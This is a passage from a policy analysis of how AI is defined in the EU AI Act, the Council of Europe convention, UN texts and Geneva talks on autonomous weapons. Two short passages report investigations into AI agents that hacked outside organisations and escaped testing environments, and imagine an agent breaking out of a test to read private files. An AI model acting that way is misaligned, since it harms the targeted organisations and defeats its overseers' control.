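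The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their stricter duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The category was therefore clear enough for the Office to sort companies by it within weeks.

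This does not show that numbers alone made enforcement faster. One main enforcer supervises a limited number of large companies under the rules on general-purpose models, whereas many national authorities apply the definition of an AI system to countless products. The high-risk duties have also been postponed. Staffing may limit enforcement more than wording does, since *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began.

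Numerical thresholds also need definitions. The Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses another 4 × 10^24 operations for these, the total rises to 1.03 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A developer who leaves out part of this work could conclude in good faith that the model is below it. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, putting the total parameter count into the formula overestimates the computation.

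Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. A company that planned to use slightly more could stay just below that figure to avoid the provider's duties for its changes, but the threshold is only indicative and the Commission could consider the circumstances.

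### How the number dates

Compute is a proxy for capability, and the relationship between them changes as training methods improve. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach a given level of performance, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in the first year could be matched two years later by one that took 10^25. The presumption would not apply to the later model, because the Act requires more than 10^25. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute.

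The number can also become too strict. As chips become cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, including those whose models are well behind the leaders. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its definition changes as the technology advances, while the number stays fixed. An old number can therefore cover models that don't meet the definition and miss others that do.

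The legislators expected this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold and add other indicators by delegated act when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Parliament and the Council can each block such a change. They had been unwilling to let the Commission alter the list of AI techniques this way, but the threshold was easier to delegate because it only creates a presumption. The category itself remains in the Act, and the Commission can use it to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This combines a rule for clear cases with a standard for the rest, and it can keep up with technology if the Commission uses its powers.

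A compute threshold would be of little use for defining an AI system, however. Training a logistic regression with 20 variables on a million past loans, with 100 passes through the records, takes roughly 10^10 operations. That is 10^15 times less than the threshold in Article 51, but the model can be used to decide who gets a mortgage. Linklaters suggested instead presuming that, for the time being, only certain technologies, such as machine learning, count as AI. That would be easier to apply than the seven elements, but it would restore a list of techniques and with it the incentive to use unlisted ones.

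Even for the largest models, an important part of the Act's scope depends on its wording. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. Part of the difficulty is probably that the Act applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models, a phrase that remains in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and that its definition excludes models used only for research before their release. This exclusion can apply even to a model that exceeds 10^25 operations many times over. If the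 agents ran on unreleased models, the AI Office might have to argue that these were later versions of models already on sale, since its guidelines treat a provider's further training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

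## The Council of Europe convention and the dispute over whom it binds

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Negotiators of this Framework Convention fought over whether it should cover private companies as well as governments, but there is little sign that they fought over its definition of an AI system, which is almost the same as the one in the OECD's recommendation.

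### Who negotiated

The Council of Europe has 46 member states. In 2021 its Committee of Ministers, which represents their governments, decided to create a Committee on Artificial Intelligence to draft the treaty. The new committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. The Explanatory Report on the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part as observers. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 observers represented civil society and industry.

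Observer states had much better access than other observers. Any state that might join the treaty could attend the drafting group, where governments worked out compromises before each plenary session. Civil society and industry could attend only the plenaries. The same limit applied to Ævarsdóttir, who followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians that advises the Council of Europe's governments. She writes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024) that the drafting group settled the Convention's scope at the very end and left the plenary no time for meaningful debate.

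The observer states also had leverage because the treaty would not bind them unless they ratified it. The Council of Europe wanted the treaty to have global reach, so a text that kept out the United States, Canada and Japan would have failed one of the Council's aims even if all 46 members supported it.

### From "algorithmic system" to the OECD's wording

The committee's Chair prepared a draft in July 2023 that did not yet use the OECD's wording. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined an AI system as any "algorithmic system", or combination of such systems, that used "computational methods derived from statistics or other mathematical techniques" and that either generated content or assisted or replaced human decision-making.

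This definition was very broad. It would have covered the Austrian employability score whether officials chose the weights or a regression produced them, because adding up weighted variables is a mathematical technique and the score assists a decision. Its drawback is that it would also have covered a spreadsheet that helps a manager set a budget.

The July draft also let the future Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the states that join the treaty, interpret the definition in line with technological developments. This could have kept the definition up to date, but states would have joined without knowing how the Conference might later interpret it. EU legislators had objected to the Commission's power over Annex I for a similar reason.

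The committee had not yet discussed the Chair's definition when the draft came out. The OECD revised its definition on 8 November. The next draft, published on 18 December, adopted the OECD's wording and dropped the sentence about the Conference (Council of Europe, 2023). The new definition had no square brackets, although the draft still contained three rival versions of the treaty's scope. The only later changes to the definition were a comma or two and the replacement of "is" with "means".

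In the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, Article 2 reads:

| Part of the definition | OECD, 2023 | Convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | "AI system" | "artificial intelligence system" |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit" | the same |
| Method | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | the same |
| Outputs | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | the same |
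| Effect | "can influence" physical or virtual environments | "may influence" them |
| Variation | autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment | the same |

"Can" suggests an ability and "may" a possibility, but it is hard to think of a system that would meet only one of these conditions. Unlike Article 3(1) of the AI Act, neither text requires autonomy.

The Explanatory Report says the drafters chose this text because of the quality of the OECD's work and to harmonise terminology across countries. They wanted it to be precise but "sufficiently abstract and flexible to stay valid despite future technological developments". States may specify the definition further in their own laws "without limiting its scope".

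The Explanatory Report also contrasts AI with simpler software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons", the phrase the Council of the EU used in its 2022 recital. For more detail, it refers to the OECD's memorandum, which counts some hand-built systems as AI. The status of an expert system is therefore as unclear under the Convention as under the AI Act, and the report cannot settle it because it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

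This uncertainty matters less than it does in the AI Act, at least for harmless products. The Convention covers only activities that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the drafters wanted states to read the definition together with that limit. An ordinary thermostat is therefore outside the treaty, whether or not it infers anything.

### Whether the treaty should cover companies

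Early drafts treated companies and governments alike. The International Chamber of Commerce, an observer for business, noted in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) that the first draft covered both private and public uses of AI. It expected individual states to decide the exact rules. The July 2023 draft did not distinguish between public and private users either.

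How the drafts treated private companies

| Draft | Coverage |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The same as for public authorities |
| December 2023, Option A | The same as for public authorities |
| December 2023, Option B | The treaty applies to public authorities, and states take "appropriate steps" on companies |
| December 2023, Option C | The treaty applies to both, but states address the risks from companies "progressively" |
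| Proposals before the last session, March 2024 | The treaty applies to companies unless a state opts out |
| Final text | Each state chooses how to address companies |

Some governments opposed equal coverage and wanted to exclude companies. Ævarsdóttir describes them as a minority and does not name them, but civil society groups clearly regarded the United States as one of them. In a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, the groups argued that if his department was worried about a conflict with American law, it should take an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards they were prepared to establish.

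There is a reasonable case for limiting a treaty to public bodies. A government can more easily promise to control its own use of AI than promise new laws for a whole economy, especially if its legislature has not agreed on any. Countries also regulate business differently, so fewer might ratify a broader treaty, and it would then protect fewer people. Ævarsdóttir accepted that flexible wording would make it easier for states with different legal traditions to join.

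The critics replied that companies develop and use many of the AI systems that affect people's rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, added that a treaty covering only public authorities would contradict the committee's mandate, which called for an instrument "of a transversal character". The Parliamentary Assembly pointed out that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. A new treaty that did less for people harmed by companies would be a step back from that principle.

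The final compromise is in Article 3. Each state must apply the whole Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other private actors and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". The Explanatory Report says that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, but that a state may rely on administrative and voluntary measures without passing a new law.

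An opt-out clause would have applied the full treaty to companies by default, unless a state publicly excluded them, and one proposal set strict conditions for doing that. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted such a clause. Under Article 3, by contrast, full coverage and "other appropriate measures" are equally normal choices, a result she calls "à la carte".

The negotiators wrote both positions into the article and required each state to declare which one it had taken, whereas the Security Council had used an ambiguous phrase to hide its disagreement over Iraq. Other governments and the public can therefore see what a state has accepted, although the word "appropriate" does not specify how much the state will do.

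As a further concession, federal states may enter a reservation that limits their obligations to fit the division of powers between the central government and the constituent states. The Convention still binds the central government, but where a matter belongs to the constituent states, it may only have to inform them of the rules and encourage them to comply. The Convention allows no other reservations.

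### National security, defence and research

The July 2023 draft had no separate exemption for national security. It allowed exceptions to its principles only where a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. By December there were four competing proposals on the issue. The strictest would have let a state restrict the treaty if this was necessary to protect "essential" security interests and the activities complied with international law.

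The final text is much looser. A state does not have to apply the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and those interests do not have to be essential or at risk. The wording on international law has also changed from "if" the activities comply to "with the understanding that" they do, so a government could argue that the exemption assumes compliance but is not conditional on it. Critics would answer that the states' human rights obligations apply in any case, and the Explanatory Report supports them on that point.

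The Convention does not define national security, so each government will in practice make the first decision on whether its own activities qualify. The drafters tried to set limits. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake, and a system that serves both security and other purposes remains covered for the other purposes. The Convention therefore applies when police use facial recognition to find a burglar, but governments probably do not have to apply it when police use the same software to find a suspected foreign spy.

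The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The drafters copied this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's scope.

Research on systems not yet made available for use is also exempt, unless the testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under this wording, the Convention would probably cover an unreleased AI agent that broke out of a test and read private files. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models.

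### A hiring tool in Norway and Ukraine

When they signed, Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" instead. Suppose that both ratify without changing these declarations and employers in both countries use the same program to score job applications. The program learned from records of past hiring decisions, so it is an AI system under Article 2 wherever anyone uses it.

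What the Convention would require for the same tool

| Who uses the tool | Norway | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry | Chapters II to VI | Chapters II to VI |
| A contractor hiring on the ministry's behalf | Chapters II to VI | Chapters II to VI |
| A company hiring its own staff | Chapters II to VI | "Other appropriate measures" |
| An intelligence service hiring analysts | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing |

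Suppose the tool gives women lower scores because the employer hired few of them in the past. If a ministry rejects a woman because of her score, both states must have measures in place to assess and document this kind of risk. If the tool can significantly affect human rights, they must also ensure that she can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority.

If a company rejects her, Norway has the same duties. Ukraine could try to meet its obligation with a voluntary code for recruiters, which might not give her any way to find out how the tool scored her. She would still have whatever protection Ukrainian discrimination law and existing human rights treaties offer, because the Convention does not allow a state to reduce that protection. The difference between the two countries comes entirely from their declarations, so a better definition of an AI system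 would not remove it.

The EU has chosen full coverage, declaring that it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies by implementing the AI Act. If a company's hiring tool used logistic regression, the Commission's guidelines might place it outside the Act, although Article 2 of the Convention does not exclude regression. A rejected applicant could argue that the EU had narrowed the shared definition, which the drafters said parties should not do. The EU could reply that other laws also protect her, since it declared that other EU legislation may contribute.

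### How the duties became weaker

While governments argued about scope, many of the duties lost force.

Duties in the July 2023 draft and the final Convention

| Subject | July 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with a machine | People have "the right to know" and, where appropriate, the option of a human | States "seek to ensure" that people are told, "as appropriate for the context" |
| Unacceptable uses | States set up mechanisms for a ban, moratorium or other measure | States "assess the need" for one |
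| Safety | States ensure that adequate safety and security requirements are in place | States take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability |
| Work on reducing risks | States require publication, where appropriate | States require documentation |

The December draft also contained an article on protecting health, with the environment in brackets, and a bracketed article on whistleblowers. The final Convention has neither article. Its preamble encourages states to consider wider effects on health and the environment, and its article on public consultation refers to environmental implications, but the Convention does not mention whistleblowers.

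The comparison somewhat exaggerates the retreat, because most of the July duties were the Chair's proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed. Some provisions also became stronger. The article on remedies added a right to an effective way to complain, and states accepted a duty to report on how they apply the Convention, including how they apply it to companies. Ævarsdóttir sees the reports as compensation for the compromise on scope.

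The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, objected that phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate" weaken the commitments. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that such general provisions would inevitably lead states to apply the Convention differently. Linos and Pegram found that flexible recommendations in the Paris Principles worked no better than making no recommendation, which gives these objections some support. But those principles were not binding, whereas a state that must "seek to ensure" something is at least legally obliged to try.

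The Parliamentary Assembly debated the draft on 18 April 2024. It approved the text unanimously, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. But the Assembly's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and proposed eleven amendments. These would have narrowed the security exemption, deleted the defence exemption and restored whistleblower protection. The Assembly did not try to reopen the compromise on companies, a step Ævarsdóttir thought unrealistic. The governments adopted the Convention a month later without any of the amendments.

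### Signatures without entry into force

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and appears to be the only signatory to have done so by early December.

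The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that are. Fifteen member states have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU country has signed separately. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the Convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more states ratified before the end of December 2026, the Convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

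The negotiators weakened the text for everyone partly to gain members, and their concessions on scope may have helped to attract signatures. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed, but the other six observer states have not. It is impossible to know how many would have signed a treaty that covered companies fully. Signing does not oblige a state to carry out the Convention, and none of the five has ratified it, so none is a member yet.

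### Whether the parties can tighten it later

Supporters of the Convention argue that a broad framework is a starting point. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger text, thinks follow-up committees helped make the organisation's data protection and cybercrime conventions global benchmarks. He thinks the Conference of the Parties could do the same for the AI convention. The Parliamentary Assembly hopes that reporting and peer pressure will gradually persuade states to cover companies. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) asks signatories to cover them from the start.

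Once the treaty is in force, each state must send the Conference a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference will also be able to identify problems, hold public hearings, help to settle disputes and make specific recommendations on what the Convention means. The July 2023 draft had only let it consider questions of interpretation. If all the parties supported a recommendation, it could also count under the Vienna rules as a later agreement on the treaty's meaning.

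But these recommendations are not binding, and the Convention sets up no court to decide whether a voluntary code is an "appropriate" measure. If two states disagree about that, they must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each state must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. That body may matter more than the Conference, but it will check only what its own government has accepted.

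Changing the text is harder still. An amendment approved by the Committee of Ministers takes effect only after every party accepts it, so a single state can block a stricter rule on companies by doing nothing. The same procedure applies to the definition in Article 2. If the OECD revises its text again, which it can do quickly, Article 2 will keep the old wording until every party accepts the new one.

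States that want stricter rules have other ways to get them. They can negotiate a further treaty among themselves on a particular use of AI, or give people more protection in national law, which the Convention expressly permits. They can also change their declarations on companies at any time. The drafters expected states that began with "other appropriate measures" to do more as their regulation of business developed. Ukraine could accept full coverage by sending the Secretary General a new declaration, and Norway could withdraw its acceptance in the same way.

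## UN texts that leave AI undefined

Delegations to UN bodies have agreed on several texts about AI that do not define it. This avoids a dispute over what counts as AI and leaves each government to decide for itself. Many of the governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention had already accepted its definition of an AI system at the OECD, but UN bodies include nearly every country, and most had no part in writing that definition.

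### UNESCO's reasons for not defining AI

In November 2019 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a background paper for the experts who would draft it, advised against an authoritative definition of AI. Researchers had never agreed on one, and "AI" can mean different things in different contexts, so a definition "might be counterproductive". The paper suggested describing AI by the human abilities it imitates, or as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power. It acknowledged that critics could object even to the second, simpler description, since AI might not need all three.

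A month later, the 24 experts gave another reason in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), writing that a single definition "would need to change over time, in accordance with technological developments". The text that states approved in 2021 still gives this reason and does not mention the lack of agreement. The explanation is tactful because it criticises nobody's definition. It is also partly right, since the OECD revised its own definition two years after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. But the experts did write a description of AI, which can also become outdated.

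The approved version of UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes AI systems as able to process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically includes reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. According to the text, their models and algorithms produce "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks", using methods such as machine learning and machine reasoning.

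The boundary of AI is less clear in UNESCO's Recommendation than in the OECD's definition. Deep Blue chose its chess moves largely by search, which the Recommendation lists as a method of machine reasoning, but it had little capacity to learn. A thermostat controls the heating, and readers have to decide whether that resembles intelligence. They seldom need to settle such cases, because states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis".

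UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its description of AI gives prediction and decision-making as examples of AI outputs and does not mention text or images, but the list is open. UNESCO applied the Recommendation to ChatGPT in 2023 without amending it. Nobody stood to lose anything from that reading, so it was an easy test of the open wording.

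### What changed between the drafts

The experts revised their text after a public consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments. Governments then commented, UNESCO's secretariat revised the draft again, and officials from 102 member states negotiated it online in April and June 2021. The experts' version of September 2020, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), differs from the approved text in several places.

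Changes to UNESCO's description of AI

| Element | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Features the text addresses | Those of ethical relevance "on which there is large international consensus" | Those of ethical relevance |
| What AI systems are | "technological systems" | "systems" |
| Autonomy | "some aspects of autonomy" | "varying degrees of autonomy" |
| Robots and connected devices | Listed among the methods of AI | Listed among the things that can use AI |
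| Security issues | "weaponization" | "security and policing" and "dual use" |

According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), negotiators disagreed in April about whether AI systems are technological or "socio-technological", a term that also covers the people and organisations around the software. For the Austrian employability score, that would include the caseworkers who act on the score. The delegates put the paragraph in brackets, and in June they settled the dispute by deleting "technological" so that the text would cover the broadest range of systems. But the next part of the paragraph still calls AI systems "information-processing technologies", and a government that wants to assess only the software can cite that phrase.

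It is less clear who replaced "weaponization" with "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. The secretariat or the negotiators could have done it. The new term is milder, but it describes a problem that later UN texts have handled badly.

### How a phrase becomes agreed language

Diplomats call wording "agreed language" once states have accepted it. They like to reuse it because a delegation cannot easily object to a phrase it has already accepted. UNESCO's list of grounds for non-discrimination shows how wording can be reused within one document.

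The experts' first draft said that human dignity does not depend on characteristics such as national origin, legal status, religion, or "gender and sexual orientation". In April 2021 the negotiators could not agree on a list of such grounds for paragraphs 13 and 19. A working group drafted one, but the full meeting did not approve it. During consultations before the June session, delegations accepted the working group's list for paragraphs 28 and 74, then put the same words into paragraphs 13 and 19, which removed the brackets there.

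The agreed list includes race, colour, age and disability and ends with "any other grounds", but it does not mention sexual orientation. One government can read "any other grounds" as covering sexual orientation, while another can point out that the list omits it. Delegates reused the list in four paragraphs, which spared them from repeating the argument but left the same ambiguity in each one.

Delegates also borrow from older documents. Some objected to the word "constitutions" because not every country has a written one, so the meeting took "constitutional practice" from UNESCO's rules of procedure. Poland and Morocco complained that a constitution and constitutional practice are different things. Their objection was reasonable, but the others preferred a phrase UNESCO already used.

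### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" systems

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, adopted on 21 March 2024, does not define AI. The United States proposed the resolution, and its main phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", also appears in the title of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which did define AI. Russia and China might have found an OECD definition hard to accept because they are not members.

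The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes such systems as AI systems "in the non-military domain" that are, among other things, human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of privacy. Their life cycle runs from "pre-design" to decommissioning. The preamble explains "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" mainly with more adjectives, and it uses the term "artificial intelligence systems" without defining it.

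The resolution's description of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems would work badly as a definition of which systems it covers. Developers cannot fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, so a popular chatbot might not qualify as "explainable", and the resolution's call to promote such systems would then not cover it. The description makes more sense as a goal, and the resolution refers to these qualities as a "standard".

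The civilian limit is also awkwardly placed in the explanation of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. Paragraph 5 omits those three adjectives when it calls on states to stop using "artificial intelligence systems" that cannot comply with human rights law. Read literally, this could include a military system. The sponsors probably did not intend that, and a government could reply that the whole resolution is about civilian AI.

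### What the civilian limit achieved

American officials negotiated the resolution over three months and more than 40 hours of sessions, with "lots of heated conversations", including with Russia and China (Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024)). The General Assembly then adopted it without a vote, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists China among the 123 co-sponsors.

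Leaving out military AI probably made consensus easier to reach, since states were already arguing about autonomous weapons in Geneva. The Assembly had to vote to pass a separate resolution on military AI in December 2024, and Russia and North Korea voted against it. The two texts differ in other ways, but the vote suggests that a combined resolution would have had less support.

Resolution 78/265 does not explain where the non-military domain ends. If a company sells the same language model to a hospital and an army, whether the model falls within that domain could depend on who uses it or on what they use it for.

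Is the same model in the military domain?

| Activity | If the user decides | If the purpose decides |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital schedules operations | No | No |
| An army calculates salaries | Yes | Doubtful |
| An army plans air strikes | Yes | Yes |
| The company trains the model before selling it | No | Unclear if it expects both customers |

The last case is the hardest because the resolution covers design and development, and the company trains the model only once. If it trains the model on unreliable data, both customers get the same flaws. The EU's AI Act is clearer about mixed use. It exempts systems placed on the market or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the army's use does not exempt the hospital's.

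### From the Global Digital Compact to the scientific panel

Later UN texts kept the same wording. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, also limited to the "non-military domain". Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post that more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, China's ambassador said that the military side of AI was also very important, but referred to the Geneva talks and a possible separate resolution.

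World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, in September 2024. It applies the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to emerging technologies in general and repeats the life-cycle stages from the March resolution. Like the resolution, it does not define AI. It commits states to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance.

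The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. It limited their activities to the non-military domain and added that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The added wording suggests that the exclusion depends more on what AI is used for than on who uses it, so the panel could arguably study an army's payroll software. It doesn't settle whether the panel could study a model whose developer has both military and civilian customers.

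The limit has already affected the panel's work. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts acting in a personal capacity, leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons. It discusses the malicious use of chemical and biological technology by non-state groups, but not in the military domain. If a model could help people make a dangerous virus, the panel could assess the risk from terrorists but not from an army's laboratory, even though much of the evidence about the model's abilities would be the same.

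The panel describes AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". The rest of its description mostly follows the OECD's wording on inference, autonomy and adaptiveness, but adds "actions" to the outputs and omits objectives and environments. The emphasis on learning could exclude expert systems with hand-written rules, but the panel also calls AI "a moving target" and includes such older methods in AI's history. It describes an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools available to it.

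These descriptions do not bind governments, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the UN's views. The UN's Global Dialogue, scheduled for July 2026, does not appear to have defined any terms.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's description of AI leaves out the people who build it. In 2023 the OECD stopped describing a system's objectives as "human-defined", and the panel left out objectives altogether. Salvaggio fears that countries without their own AI research will copy the panel's description into policy. He is right about the description, but "erases" is too strong for the whole report, which explains that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The omission would matter more in a law that had to identify who is responsible for a system.

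### Who has relied on these texts

UNESCO's member states are expected to report on their use of the Recommendation about every four years. The Recommendation also led to two assessment tools. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines how well prepared a country is for AI, and the Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular system. A UNESCO flyer presents the tools as a response to the impossibility of regulating every aspect of AI without stifling innovation.

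Russia argued during the negotiations that the readiness methodology and the impact assessment should be available only on request and that the draft overemphasized evaluation. Most other delegations disagreed. Dozens of governments have since used the readiness methodology, the General Assembly took note of both tools in resolution 78/265, and the scientific panel cites the methodology in its discussion of national AI capacity. Neither tool requires a precise definition of AI. A country can find out whether it has enough trained staff without deciding whether logistic regression is AI, and an official who starts an impact assessment has already chosen the system to assess.

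The Recommendation had less influence on how later laws defined AI. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) suggested that the Recommendation could inform the rules the EU and the Council of Europe were writing. Both bodies needed a definition of AI to set the scope of their rules, and they used the OECD's. The Recommendation could still have influenced what those rules require.

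Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, was more worried about other undefined terms, such as "ethical values" and "just" societies. Governments could interpret these in ways that conflict with their human rights obligations. That is a more serious risk than uncertainty about whether borderline software counts as AI, since a government could use its own idea of a just society to defend a system that is clearly AI, such as one that monitors political opponents.

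Leaving AI undefined has caused few problems so far, because these texts impose few duties that anyone could escape by disputing what the term means. The civilian limit has had a clearer effect because it determines what the panel may study. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and the limit will apply to it unless the Assembly changes the mandate.

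## Negotiating what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The UN General Assembly limited its resolutions of March and July 2024 to civilian AI while states argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva. The expert group there had to describe these weapons to propose rules for them. Many armed forces already owned missiles that steer themselves, so delegations cared a great deal about which weapons the description would cover. The Chair's drafts and the transcripts of the last week of talks record the dispute almost word for word. However, the transcripts are automatic and unofficial, and one repeatedly has "little force" where speakers must have said "lethal force", so they are more reliable for the arguments than for the exact words.

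### The drafts from 2024 to 2026

The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated drafts in July and November 2024. The November draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Norway later recalled that the definition had once covered systems that could identify or select a target, and did not require them to do both. The May 2025 draft dropped "identify", and delegations debated that change in September 2025. By December, the text included the word again, now as a requirement.

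How the opening sentence changed

| Version | How the parts belong together | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | Identifies or selects a target, and engages it |
| May 2025 | "integrated combination" | "can select and engage" |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | The same |
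| Chair's revision, 31 August 2026 | Components "that operate together" | Identifies, selects and engages "with lethal force" |
| Adopted, 4 September 2026 | Components "operating together" | "is capable of" doing all three "in a way that results in loss of life" |

In every version, the system does this without human intervention. The term for the person who would intervene changed from "human user" in May 2025 to "human operator" in December and "human being operating the system" in the adopted text. The United States had asked for "human being" because "human" is awkward as a noun, and nobody objected.

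Three subparagraphs followed the opening sentence in the drafts. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, subparagraph A provided that a system is still covered if a human operator sets its target parameters. Subparagraph B covered weapons used without killing anyone. Subparagraph C let states modify the description later and exclude certain types of system.

The June 2026 draft added an exclusion to subparagraph A. The first sentence still covered systems for which a person had designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". A new second sentence excluded a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway called this draft "a marked step back" because the new sentence narrowed the scope. Turkey would accept changes to the paragraph only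 if the exclusion stayed in full.

### Whether the weapon has to kill

China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", which was in the Group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many others thought it unnecessary. According to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, they argued that the law of war does not classify weapons by whether they kill, that death is an effect of using a weapon and not a property of it, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects.

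As a compromise, the Chair kept "lethal" in the name and used subparagraph B to prevent the word from narrowing the scope. In September 2025 he also added a sentence defining "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person, but removed it within the week.

Several states sought changes to this compromise on 31 August 2026. Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention death because the definition would otherwise include weapons that had only damaged infrastructure, which Russia considered outside the mandate. The United States, India and Israel asked for "with lethal force". Norway objected to wording based on results, since nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until someone had fired it. When the Chair added "with lethal force" that afternoon, Panama asked whether the definition would still cover a weapon that severed a civilian's limb without killing her. According to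 the United Nations transcript, the Chair answered that he needed the phrase to get consensus. Switzerland suggested the single word "force" instead, and the United States was open to that.

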